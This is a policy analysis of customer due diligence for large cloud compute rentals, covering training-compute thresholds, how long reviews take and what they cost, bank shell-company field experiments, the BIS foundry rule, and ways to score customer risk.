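A cloud provider can easily switch off a customer's machines. AWS does this routinely at the end of a Capacity Block, sending an automatic notice 10 minutes before shutdown begins. Training software normally saves the model at intervals, so a customer that has time to save its work can resume later from nearly the same point.

The idle chips are the larger expense. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $7 million a day at $2.95 an hour per chip, so a two-week pause would cost about $99 million. Take-or-pay contracts and Google's reservation terms don't settle who should pay when the provider causes the pause. A provider that feared a lawsuit might hesitate to suspend anyone, so a rule would have to specify who pays if the customer turns out to be innocent.

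Stopping a run for good becomes more expensive and less useful as the run goes on. A customer stopped at 10% of a 10^26-FLOP run has spent about $21 million on chips. A customer stopped at 80% has spent about $166 million and has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which may already have most of the abilities that worried the regulator. If the customer has copied the saved files, it could finish the run elsewhere on 10,000 H100s in about 59 days.

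A late suspension works only if the provider also stops the customer from taking the partly trained model away. That means blocking access to the customer's property, a much more serious step than refusing to rent the customer more chips. The provider would probably want a government order first, and waiting for one could use up the few days left. An early review avoids most of these problems, although the provider still needs the power to suspend a customer that lied or changed its plans.

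### Data on lead times and review times

Providers could settle much of the timing question with records they already have. For each large order, they would need the dates of the first request, the contract, the delivery and the customer's first use of the chips. They could publish the results by order size without naming customers. Separate figures for periods of shortage and surplus would show whether the long lead times of 2026 are typical.

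They would also have to measure how long the closer checks take. A trial should include companies with several layers of foreign ownership, since an average based mostly on well-known domestic companies would be too low. The slowest reviews matter most. If half took less than 10 days but one in ten took more than 45, a provider that allowed 20 days would regularly have to either delay a delivery or let an unchecked customer start.

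If nine in ten large orders came at least 56 days before delivery and nine in ten reviews finished within 30 days, checks at contract would delay few customers, and there would be little reason to risk waiting for a usage warning. If a surplus of chips cut the usual lead time to a week, it would be better to clear customers before they order. Figures on how much reserved capacity goes unused would show how many early reviews were unnecessary.

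## What enhanced checks would ask, and what they can establish

How long a review takes depends on what the provider asks for and how much of it the provider tries to confirm. Suppose a two-year-old company called Larch wants 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model that designs drugs. The order costs about $64 million at $2.95 per GPU-hour and provides about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. Larch has never rented on this scale, so the provider starts a review.

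The identity questions come mostly from banking. Egan and Heim adapt them in the most detail, asking for proof of incorporation, the articles of association, and lists of directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and owners, they also want aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number.

The questions about the AI work have no real counterpart in banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that large customers document their intended AI projects and confirm that they comply with safety regulations. Egan and Heim would ask about safety and cybersecurity practices only if the US government made developers' voluntary commitments mandatory.

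| Item | Where it comes from | What the provider can confirm | What it takes on Larch's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Banking; most compute proposals | That the company exists and where it is registered | That it does the business it describes |
| Beneficial owners and ultimate parent | Banking; Egan and Heim for owners; the November 2026 rule for the parent | Passports, and shareholdings in reliable registers | That nobody holds shares on someone else's behalf |
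| Source of funds | Banking; a risk sign for Egan and Heim | Which account paid, and what investors signed | Where the investors got the money |
| Key staff | Egan and Heim | Their identities, and any match with a sanctions list | Who really directs the work |
| Purpose of the compute | Banking, for accounts; Egan and Heim; SB 1047 | Whether the order suits the stated work | The purpose itself |
| Intended model and deployment | *Toward a Global Regime*; partly the 2024 training reports | The size and dates of the run | The training data, and who will get the model |
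| Security measures | The 2024 training reports | An outside auditor's certificate, and some settings on the rented machines | How Larch protects copies kept elsewhere |
| Subcontractors and end users | Egan and Heim, for companies that sublet compute | Contracts with the companies Larch names | That the list is complete |
| Periodic review | Banking; Egan and Heim | New register entries, and changes in use | Changes that leave no record |

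The provider can confirm only some facts about Larch's funding. It can see that the deposit came from Larch's bank account and read the agreement with the investment fund behind it. If the fund is in a country that keeps ownership secret, the provider can ask who invested in it but may have no independent way to check the answer.

### Purpose is the hardest item to verify

Egan and Heim accept that a provider can collect a statement of purpose but may struggle to verify it. Privacy is part of what cloud companies sell, and confidential computing prevents them from looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with information already in the order, such as the type of cluster, its network and the chip-hours.

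That would expose some lies. If Larch said it wanted the chips to answer users' questions but insisted on a fast network connecting all 10,000, the provider would have reason to ask why.

But a model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons could need the same chips for the same length of time. They would differ in their training data and in how Larch used them, probably after they had left the provider's machines. Larch might also tell the truth when it signed and change its plans a month later.

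The provider could ask for evidence that would be hard to fake, such as a contract with a drug company or the employment records of several chemists. This would show that Larch's stated purpose was plausible, though not that it was the only one. A specific statement of purpose still helps because the provider can compare it with later use, whereas one as vague as "AI research" would be almost useless for that comparison.

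### Field tests of shell companies and banks

Larch's bank has presumably checked who Larch's owners are, but experiments in finance suggest the provider shouldn't rely much on that check.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares two rounds of an experiment on firms that set up companies for clients. International rules require these firms to be able to trace each company to its real owner. The researchers posed as consultants, emailed the firms asking them to set up a company, and recorded what identification the firms requested.

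In 2010–11 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms. Most didn't reply, but 22% of those that did asked for no identification. In 2020–21, after many countries had tightened their laws, about a quarter of replies asked for none. In the first round, a customer would have needed to approach 11 firms on average to get an untraceable company, and in the second, 10. The two samples differed, so the slight worsening may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of improvement.

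Firms in rich countries did particularly badly. In the first round, a customer had to approach about 10 firms in OECD countries to get an anonymous shell company, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres. Over 40% of the American firms that replied wanted no identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports a similar pattern among 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Given these results, the 2024 proposal on cloud customers looks unwise to waive verification for companies with only American owners.

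In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks using real companies that they had registered themselves. They sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks on behalf of a dozen companies, according to the summary of their data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison, while others came from places that banks should associate with corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing, such as Papua New Guinea, the British Virgin Islands and Pakistan.

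The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies when deciding whether to reply, offer an account or identify the owner properly. The data summary describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", but it also reports that the effects were small. The amount of business on offer made no clear difference either.

In *Behavioural Institutionalism*, an early draft of the bank study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report a reply rate of 22.7%. They found that banks refused the most alarming customers more often but did not check them more carefully. According to ICIJ, about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner.

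The draft also cites a more direct test of enhanced checks, a 2011 review in which the UK's financial regulator reported that over half of the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks excused this by saying the customers were "very nice". Large fines have not ended such failures. *Toward a Global Regime* cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks.

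### How far the results carry over to compute

The experiments measured how firms answered an email from a stranger, not whether they would spot a forged passport. A customer who wants 10,000 H100s will usually have to deal with sales staff at length, so the results apply best to online orders and to resellers, where staff routinely handle many unfamiliar customers.

Regulators expected banks to judge each customer's risk, but the banks mostly followed a standard script. A compute threshold needs no such judgment, because billing software can apply it. The evidence from banking therefore counts more against letting providers choose which customers get closer checks than against starting the checks at a fixed volume.

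Someone still has to read the file and decide whether Larch's answers make sense, which is the kind of judgment the banks avoided. Providers might also copy the banks' habit of refusing customers who are hard to check. A start-up in Pakistan could lose access because turning it away is easier than investigating it.

### Ownership registers and reports to government

A provider would often compare Larch's answers with a government register of company owners. The public registers championed by the UK and the European Union had no way of verifying entries when Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022. The UK register then included a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". A match with such a register shows only that the customer gave the same information to the register and the provider.

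The US database has had different problems. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began collecting details of company owners in early 2024 and gave six law enforcement agencies access in a pilot. *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines how the Treasury controls that access. GAO found that agency searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed the drop on lawsuits, changes to the program and its own interim rule of March 2025, which exempted companies formed in the United States. The search figures measure how much agencies used the data, not how accurate it was.

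Banks also send the government a large number of reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the number of suspicious-activity reports filed that year at more than 4.1 million. It is hard to establish how many of them investigators use. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* describes banks' long-standing complaint that they hear little about what happens to the reports, and GAO seemed to sympathize.

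GAO has a firmer figure for the reports that banks automatically file on large cash transactions. Law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 through 2023. These reports are also the closer parallel to compute thresholds, because the amount triggers them whether or not anyone is suspicious.

Statistics from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, measure the share of investigations that use reports rather than the share of reports that get used. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the system, notes that suspicious-activity reports started only 11.7% of IRS investigations. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) gives the agency's more favourable account. Both can be right, because reports that rarely start cases may still help with those already under way.

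Whether officials read compute reports would depend largely on how many they received. They could read every report on a few dozen very large customers, but if a low boundary produced tens of thousands of reports, most would probably go unread, as the cash reports do.

### The January 2025 rule for chip foundries

Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, have much the same problem as cloud providers because a designer may lie about how powerful a chip is or hide who will get it. In a rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) presumed that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry could show otherwise.

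A designer's own statement about the chip's performance was enough only if the government had approved the designer, or if the designer was based in Taiwan or certain other countries and agreed to extra reporting. Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company had to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, initially 30 billion.

For designers relying on their location, the foundry had to fill in a form of 21 yes-or-no questions. It sent the form to BIS every quarter, with the number of chips sold. The questions included:

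- Does the company lack a website?
- Do public records contradict what it says about its business?
- Do its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of an organization on a US government screening list?
- Is any company in its ownership chain headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country?
- Is the order inconsistent with the company's size?
- Has it refused to answer questions about end users and end uses?

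A "yes" that the foundry could not resolve counted as a warning sign, and the foundry had to investigate further before going ahead.

Most of these questions would work on a cloud provider's form with little change. Larch would probably get a "yes" for the size of its order, which it could explain with its investment agreement. The form is better at catching careless front companies than careful ones, since anyone can buy a domain name and put up a website. It would also flag innocent companies. For example, one question is whether the website's IP address is in a different region from the company's office, which is common when a cloud company hosts the site.

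The transistor count is a better idea because foundries can measure it. BIS introduced it because foundries often could not check a designer's claims about performance. A cloud provider can likewise measure the size of a training run from its own records, but it has no equivalent way to measure the run's purpose.

BIS also did some of the vetting itself. Its first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia and Apple. Other designers could apply by describing their owners and any links to governments or militaries, and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. They had to report important changes promptly, because BIS treated the application as a continuing statement of fact. A cloud rule could treat a statement of purpose the same way, so Larch would have to tell the provider if its plans changed.

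### Who holds the file

Customers have good reason not to describe an unreleased model to a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so Larch might be giving its plans to a competitor. A full account of Larch's security would also be useful to a thief. Foundries faced similar limits, since BIS understood that their contracts could prohibit them from analysing a customer's confidential design files.

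Egan and Heim would leave the records with the provider. *Toward a Global Regime* would too, but it would have regulators inspect them along with the usage logs. The foundry rule went further and required every completed form to be sent to BIS.

Splitting the file between the provider and an outside reviewer would probably be best. The provider needs to know who Larch is and who is paying, but it doesn't need the model's design. Larch could give the design to a government office or an accredited auditor, which would tell the provider only whether to proceed. An outside auditor's certificate could replace the detailed description of Larch's security. But the reviewer would not see how Larch used the chips, so the provider would have to send usage records before anyone could spot a mismatch with the model plan.

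### When a check fails or remains incomplete

Missing documents, contradictory answers and a match with a sanctions list call for different responses. If Larch hasn't explained who is behind its investment fund, the provider could keep Larch below the tier boundary until it does. *Toward a Global Regime* would deny compute above the threshold to any unverified customer, and Egan and Heim suggest that a customer with unclear funding might have to explain that funding or lose access.

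If Larch's answers contradict each other, the provider should hold the order and ask why. Under normal export-control practice, a seller that can't resolve a warning sign asks BIS for an opinion or applies for a licence. A cloud rule would need a similar office for providers to consult. Otherwise, a junior compliance officer could end up deciding alone whether to lose a $64 million order. If an owner is on a sanctions list, the provider would refuse the order and report it.

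Lying should carry a separate penalty. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, which is one reason Findley and colleagues told banks nothing false in their experiment. A compute rule could also make it an offence to put false statements in the customer's file. A statement of purpose would then have some value even if it could not be verified, because investigators could use it later.

Many customers will fail the checks for innocent reasons, so a customer who fails should be able to try again. Under the foundry rule, a company that was refused a place on the approved lists could reapply, and the refusal did not create any new licence requirement.

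A dishonest customer can also try another provider. If each provider had a 10% chance of skipping the check, independently of the others, a customer who approached five would have a 41% chance of finding at least one that skipped it. With 20 providers, the chance would be 88%. Few companies can supply 10,000 H100s at short notice, so a customer above a high boundary would have few providers to try. At a lower boundary, providers would have to report refusals to an office that could warn the others, and customers would need a way to correct mistakes before one wrong refusal shut them out everywhere.

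## How many customers would each tier catch, and at what cost?

No public register lists cloud customers by the amount of compute they use, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence. Estimates based on counts of large models, company filings and the world supply of chips are fairly close for the number of very large customers, but differ by a factor of more than 100 for the number of small ones.

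To make the evidence comparable, suppose each boundary applies to a customer's total compute over 12 months, and that chips run at 40% utilization. A customer would then reach 10^26 FLOP by running about 8,000 H100s all year, 10^25 with about 800, and 10^23 with about eight, which fit in a single machine.

### Counts of large models

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached this threshold. Where developers gave too little information, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Five of the 33 models are within about 10% of the threshold, so the count could easily shift by several.

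*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects the total compute available for AI and assigns 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release. It then divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. For the end of 2026, it forecasts 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and between 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so they confirm each other less than they would if their data were independent.

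Later data provide only a partial check on the forecasts. The first forecast was 45 models above 10^25 by the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 64, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year. The same forecast put seven models above 10^26 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the compute figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

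The forecast assumes that compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later estimated that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. But the forecast's assumption that 40% of compute goes to training looks high. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year, and the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 may be too high.

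The counts are least reliable for small models. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for the database. Epoch AI warned that the true number at that level could easily be four times its projections.

### From models to customers

One customer can train several large models, so each tier would catch fewer customers than models. The 33 models came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. If that ratio holds, the forecasts for the end of 2026 imply 4 to 14 developers above 10^26 FLOP and 19 to 43 above 10^25 FLOP.

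Some of those developers would never face a cloud company's checks because they own their hardware. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI rely mostly on their own or their parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that those three used about half of the compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025. The other half was used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use.

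Model counts also leave out customers that only run models, but a provider adding up total use would count them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and AI for other uses, such as recommender systems, robotics and biology. So there could be many more large customers than large developers.

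### Company filings and cluster data

CoreWeave's revenue implies that at most four or five of its customers could have used 10^26 FLOP or more in 2024. Two customers brought in 77% of its revenue that year, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave reported about $5 billion of revenue for 2025, up 168%, which puts 2024 at about $1.9 billion. All the other customers together paid about $430 million. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $207 million, so at most two of the others could have used that much, for a total of four. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total would be five.

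By the end of 2025 no customer accounted for more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog of signed work, compared with 85% a year earlier. Its 2025 revenue of $5 billion could have come from as many as 24 customers spending $207 million each. Filings don't show how many there were, because US-listed companies only have to disclose customers that bring in at least 10% of revenue. For CoreWeave in 2025 that was about $500 million, so a customer could have used twice the 10^26 boundary without appearing in them.

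Filings contain even less information about small customers. CoreWeave told shareholders in a letter that the number of customers that have committed to spend at least $1 million, enough for about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, grew by about 150% in 2025, but the letter doesn't give the number itself. Lambda, another specialist AI cloud, says it serves tens of thousands of customers but doesn't say how much compute any of them use.

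Datasets of large clusters have a different gap, because they count machines and don't show how many tenants share them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading cluster in June 2030 will need 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours. Its use could put one customer over the boundary or hundreds. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, while another site of that size might serve thousands of companies.

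Microsoft and Alibaba have published anonymized job logs from GPU clusters, which help show how unevenly users share machines. But a log from one company's cluster can't show how many customers across the market would cross an annual compute threshold.

### An estimate from the supply of chips

The supply of chips limits how many large customers there can be. Epoch AI estimated that compute equivalent to about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. Subtracting about 6 million for the five largest developers leaves about 10 million.

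The estimate below assumes that outside customers rent between 1 million and 5 million H100s' worth of that compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All of them except Meta rent some of it out, but they also use a lot themselves. At $2.95 an hour per H100, renting 5 million would cost customers about $129 billion a year, roughly 26 times CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, which seems too high. Renting 1 million would cost about $26 billion, or about five times CoreWeave's revenue.

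The number of customers also depends on how unevenly they share the compute. Suppose customers use between one and 100,000 H100s each, and are grouped into bands of 1–10, 10–100 and so on. In a concentrated market, each band uses ten times as much compute as the band below. Training compute was about that concentrated in 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the total and the next band used 8.6%. In an evenly spread market, every band uses the same amount of compute, so each band has ten times as many customers as the band above.

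The table gives worldwide estimates for the end of 2025. They assume that somebody can add up each customer's use across providers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also rent compute and would add to the figures in the last two columns.

| Use in a year | H100s running all year | Developers implied by model counts | Customers, concentrated market | Customers, evenly spread market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
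| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 4–14 (end of 2026) | 25–130 | 10–50 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 19–43 (end of 2026) | 50–240 | 110–540 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | about 120 (May 2025) | 95–470 | 11,000–54,000 |

A tier set at 10^26 would probably catch a few dozen customers, and one at 10^25 a few hundred. The middle row is close to the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule, which a data centre would reach with about 758 H100s. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, which falls around the same row or somewhat above it.

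The two patterns produce very different estimates in the bottom row. The concentrated pattern's estimate is hard to believe, because about 120 developers would already account for much of it, and the small remainder would have to include all the companies that only run models. The true number is more likely in the thousands or tens of thousands, though many of Lambda's customers may use far less than one machine.

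These numbers will also have grown since. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If every customer's use tripled, an evenly spread market would have about three times as many customers above each fixed boundary.

A boundary tied to the frontier would avoid most of that growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028. Its 90% ranges run from 6 to 35, however, so a regulator would still have to plan for a year with many more than 16.

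### What each check would cost

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers contains the most detailed official cost estimate (Federal Register, 2024). The department estimated that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, which costs $39 at $118 an hour including overheads. It estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

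The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low case has 20 providers with 100 new accounts each, and its high case has 1,837 providers with 1,000 each. The total cost works out to about $135 per new account in the low case and $93 in the high case. In both cases, writing, updating and certifying procedures would cost more than checking the accounts.

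The high case may still be too low. The department described a market dominated by four large providers, and a company the size of AWS almost certainly opens more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. Every extra million accounts would add $39 million to the cost. The department also assumed that reporting a large training run would take only 20 minutes on average, which seems far too short for a report covering the customer's owners, its training methods and four years of security breaches.

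None of these figures gives the cost of enhanced due diligence. Dividing a bank's compliance bill by its number of customers would overstate the cost of a check, because the bill also covers transaction monitoring and reports to the government. It would also average simple checks on pensioners with savings accounts with complex checks on companies owned through several offshore trusts.

The department's wage rates allow a rough calculation instead. Suppose an ordinary enhanced review takes 40 hours of a manager's time and 10 hours from a lawyer at $157 an hour, for a total of $6,290. A difficult review, with several layers of foreign ownership, might take five times as long and cost $31,450. The hours are assumptions. The table multiplies both costs by the customer estimates above, assuming one review per customer each year. It omits the concentrated market from the bottom row, where that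 scenario is implausible.

| Boundary | Reviews a year | Cost if all are ordinary | Cost if all are difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10–130 | $63,000–$820,000 | $0.3–4.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50–540 | $0.3–3.4 million | $1.6–17 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 11,000–54,000 | $69–340 million | $350 million–$1.7 billion |

At the lowest tier boundary, enhanced reviews could cost more than basic identity checks on every foreign customer. About 27,000 ordinary reviews would cost $171.7 million, the amount in the department's high case.

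A provider could save much of that by sorting customers first. If an hour's work per customer were enough to clear three-quarters of 54,000 customers, and the rest had an ordinary review, the bill would fall from $340 million to about $90 million. The saving depends on how often a quick look is enough, and the banks' record on higher-risk customers gives some reason to doubt that it would be this large.

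The government would also have to pay for reviewing notifications. The department estimated that reviewing 500 would cost $409,200, but the inputs it lists (two officials spending ten hours each per notification, at $102.30 an hour) come to $1.02 million, or about $2,050 per notification. At that rate, reviewing 130 notifications a year would cost about $270,000, and reviewing 54,000 would cost about $110 million.

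For the largest customers, delay costs much more than staff time. Holding back 8,000 H100s for one day leaves about $566,000 of computing unused at $2.95 per GPU-hour, as much as 90 ordinary reviews cost. To keep costs down at a high boundary, a provider should therefore hire enough reviewers to finish on time, even if they are idle for part of the year.

### The burden on small providers

A small provider has fewer customers over whom to spread its fixed costs. Under the high estimate in the Federal Register, updating and certifying the procedures costs each provider about $43,000 a year. For a provider with 100 new accounts a year, that adds $432 per account to the $39 cost of the check. With 1,000 new accounts it adds $43, and with 100,000 it adds less than 50 cents.

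The department used telecommunications resellers as a stand-in for companies that resell cloud services. About 99% of the roughly 1,800 it found have fewer than 500 employees, but it had no data on how many of them sell cloud computing.

The department refused to exempt small providers because attackers could use them. That reason makes sense for hacking but is much weaker for a high compute boundary, because a small provider may not own enough chips for any customer to reach it. Performing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes at least about 3,200 H100s running at their full 16-bit peak, or about 1,600 in 8-bit arithmetic. A rule could exempt providers with fewer than 1,600 H100s without letting any single customer cross the boundary unchecked, as long as those providers reported customers who might be splitting work between companies. With a boundary of 10^23, a rule set the same way would exempt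 almost no providers, since two H100s could reach it in a year using 8-bit arithmetic.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw less of a conflict between wide coverage and cost. It advised the government to go ahead with customer identification alone for now, and to consult providers so that the checks worked without becoming a costly burden. That is easier with a $39 identity check than with a $6,290 review. ITIF doubted that even the identity checks were worth the money, because the government had released so little evidence about the threat in the nearly ten years since it first declared an emergency over it.

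### What a lower boundary buys

A lower boundary covers more of the compute customers rent, but the extra coverage quickly gets expensive. The table assumes an evenly spread market and uses the larger estimate of rented compute, equivalent to 5 million H100s. It excludes the five largest developers.

| Boundary | Customers reviewed | Share of rented compute covered | Cost at $6,290 each |
|---|---|---|---|
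| 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 22% | $0.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 540 | 42% | $3.4 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 54,000 | 82% | $340 million |

Lowering the boundary from 10^26 to 10^25 nearly doubles the coverage for about $3 million. Lowering it further to 10^23 nearly doubles the coverage again, but for about $337 million. The case for a very low boundary is even weaker in a concentrated market, because customers above 10^26 already account for 92% of rented compute and those above 10^25 for 99%.

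On these numbers, the 10^25 boundary looks like the best value if the regulator wants to cover compute. It would miss someone running a freely available model on 16 chips. The low boundary would include that customer, but reviewers would have to pick them out from tens of thousands of others.

Reviews are also a larger relative burden for smaller customers. A $6,290 review adds 0.003% to a $207 million bill and 3% to a $207,000 bill. A difficult review would add 15% to the smaller bill, and a provider might well decide the customer wasn't worth keeping.

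### The figures providers could release

Providers could replace most of this guesswork with one table. Each would report how many customers used 70,000 to 700,000 H100-hours in the past 12 months, how many used 700,000 to 7 million, and so on, along with each band's share of all hours. They would count companies with the same parent as one customer and use TPP to convert hours on other chips to H100-hours.

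We could learn a lot about how concentrated the market is from even two of those numbers. About 100 times as many customers pass 10^23 as pass 10^25 in an evenly spread market, but only about twice as many do in a concentrated one. CoreWeave could start by publishing how many customers have committed at least $1 million, which it already tracks.

The top bands might contain only two or three customers at each provider, so rivals could guess who they were. Providers could send the figures for these bands to BIS, which would publish only the industry total. BIS would also need the customers' registration numbers, or it would count a company that rents from three providers as three customers.

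For the cost estimates, providers that already vet large customers could report how many staff hours each review takes, with separate figures for domestic companies, foreign companies and companies with several layers of owners. If an ordinary review took four hours rather than 50, the cost of 54,000 reviews would be about $27 million at the same mix of wages, and a low boundary would be much easier to defend.

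## Does volume work better combined with other signals?

At a boundary of 10^23 FLOP, reviewers might have to find one dangerous customer among tens of thousands, and knowing how much compute each one rents doesn't help them much. Banks have the same problem with ordinary accounts, so they score each customer on several signs of risk at once. A compute provider could do this too, with volume as one input.

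### How a risk score is built

The Financial Action Task Force's standards for banks group signs of higher risk by customer, country, product and delivery channel. A customer is riskier if it has an unusually complex ownership structure or nominee shareholders, who hold shares on someone else's behalf. Country risks include sanctions, widespread corruption and weak controls on money laundering. A product is riskier if it allows anonymous payments, and a delivery channel is riskier if the bank never meets the customer. Under the standards, the size of a customer's transactions can also raise or lower the overall risk.

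Each bank decides how much each sign counts, adds up the total, and chooses the scores that trigger closer checks. A match with a sanctions list should stay outside the score, because otherwise a good website and a long payment history could cancel it out.

### Three ways to include volume

In an invented example, four customers each want H100s for 90 days, and the provider scores each customer from 0 to 5 on each of the four factors. One is a laboratory that negotiated its contract in person. Another is a shell company that signed up online and has a nominee shareholder. A third is a reseller that won't name the companies that will use its chips.

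Volume gets 1 point below 100,000 H100-hours and one more at each tenfold step, up to 5 points above 100 million.

| Customer | H100s | Customer risk | Country | Product | Channel | Total before volume | Volume points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large known laboratory | 50,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| New shell company | 500 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| University | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
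| Reseller | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 |

With a gate, the provider looks at the other factors only if the customer's volume exceeds a threshold, here 10^25 FLOP (about 7 million H100-hours). With a weighted score, it adds the volume points to the points for the other factors. With a multiplier, it multiplies the other factors' points by the volume points.

| Customer | Gate | Weighted score | Multiplier |
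|---|---|---|---|
| Large known laboratory | 3 (second) | 8 (third) | 15 (third) |
| New shell company | Not scored | 17 (first) | 42 (second) |
| University | Not scored | 5 (fourth) | 6 (fourth) |
| Reseller | 12 (first) | 16 (second) | 48 (first) |

The gate is the cheapest design because the provider investigates only two customers, but it misses the shell company, which would spend about $3.2 million at $2.95 an hour. The weighted score ranks the shell company first but gives the laboratory only 8 points, even though the laboratory could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the shell company. That ranking makes sense if the provider is looking for customers who hide their identities, but not if the government wants to know about every very large training run.

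The multiplier treats risk as the chance of misuse times the damage a customer could do, which is probably the best description of the problem. But a customer with no points on the other factors scores zero no matter how many chips it rents.

The rankings also depend on numbers that nobody has tested. The shell company and the reseller tie at 20 if the weighted score counts volume twice, but the reseller leads by 24 to 23 if it counts volume three times. If the multiplier uses millions of H100-hours instead of points, the laboratory scores 324, the reseller 130 and the shell company 15, so the ranking is mostly by size again.

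A provider could avoid some of this by using two triggers. Every customer above 10^25 FLOP would get the closer checks, whatever its score. Below that level, the provider would score customers who rent more than a minimum amount of compute and review the highest scorers.

### Signs proposed for compute

The most detailed official list is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gives 11 red flags and seven recommended checks. BIS wrote it mainly for companies that sell chips. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn, which thought BIS also expected more diligence from cloud providers.

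Most of the flags fit the four factors, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Factor | Red flag for a chip seller | Version for a cloud provider | Innocent customer who might show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Little online presence, or only a virtual office | The same, for the company renting chips | A start-up whose staff work from home |
| Country | Seller can't establish where the headquarters or ultimate parent is | The same | A joint venture with two equal owners |
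| Product | Order doesn't fit the buyer's line of business | Cluster is too large for the customer's staff or funding | A drug company starting its first AI project |
| Channel | Cloud operator can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Reseller won't describe its customers | A reseller with strict confidentiality contracts |

One flag is out of date. BIS tells sellers to be wary of customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This was a reasonable way to spot demand caused by the controls in 2025, but as of December 2026 it covers every AI company less than four years old.

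BIS also uses volume as a reason for extra scrutiny. It recommends a closer look at data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because they could give companies in countries of concern access to a lot of computing power. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling. That is about nine times the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule.

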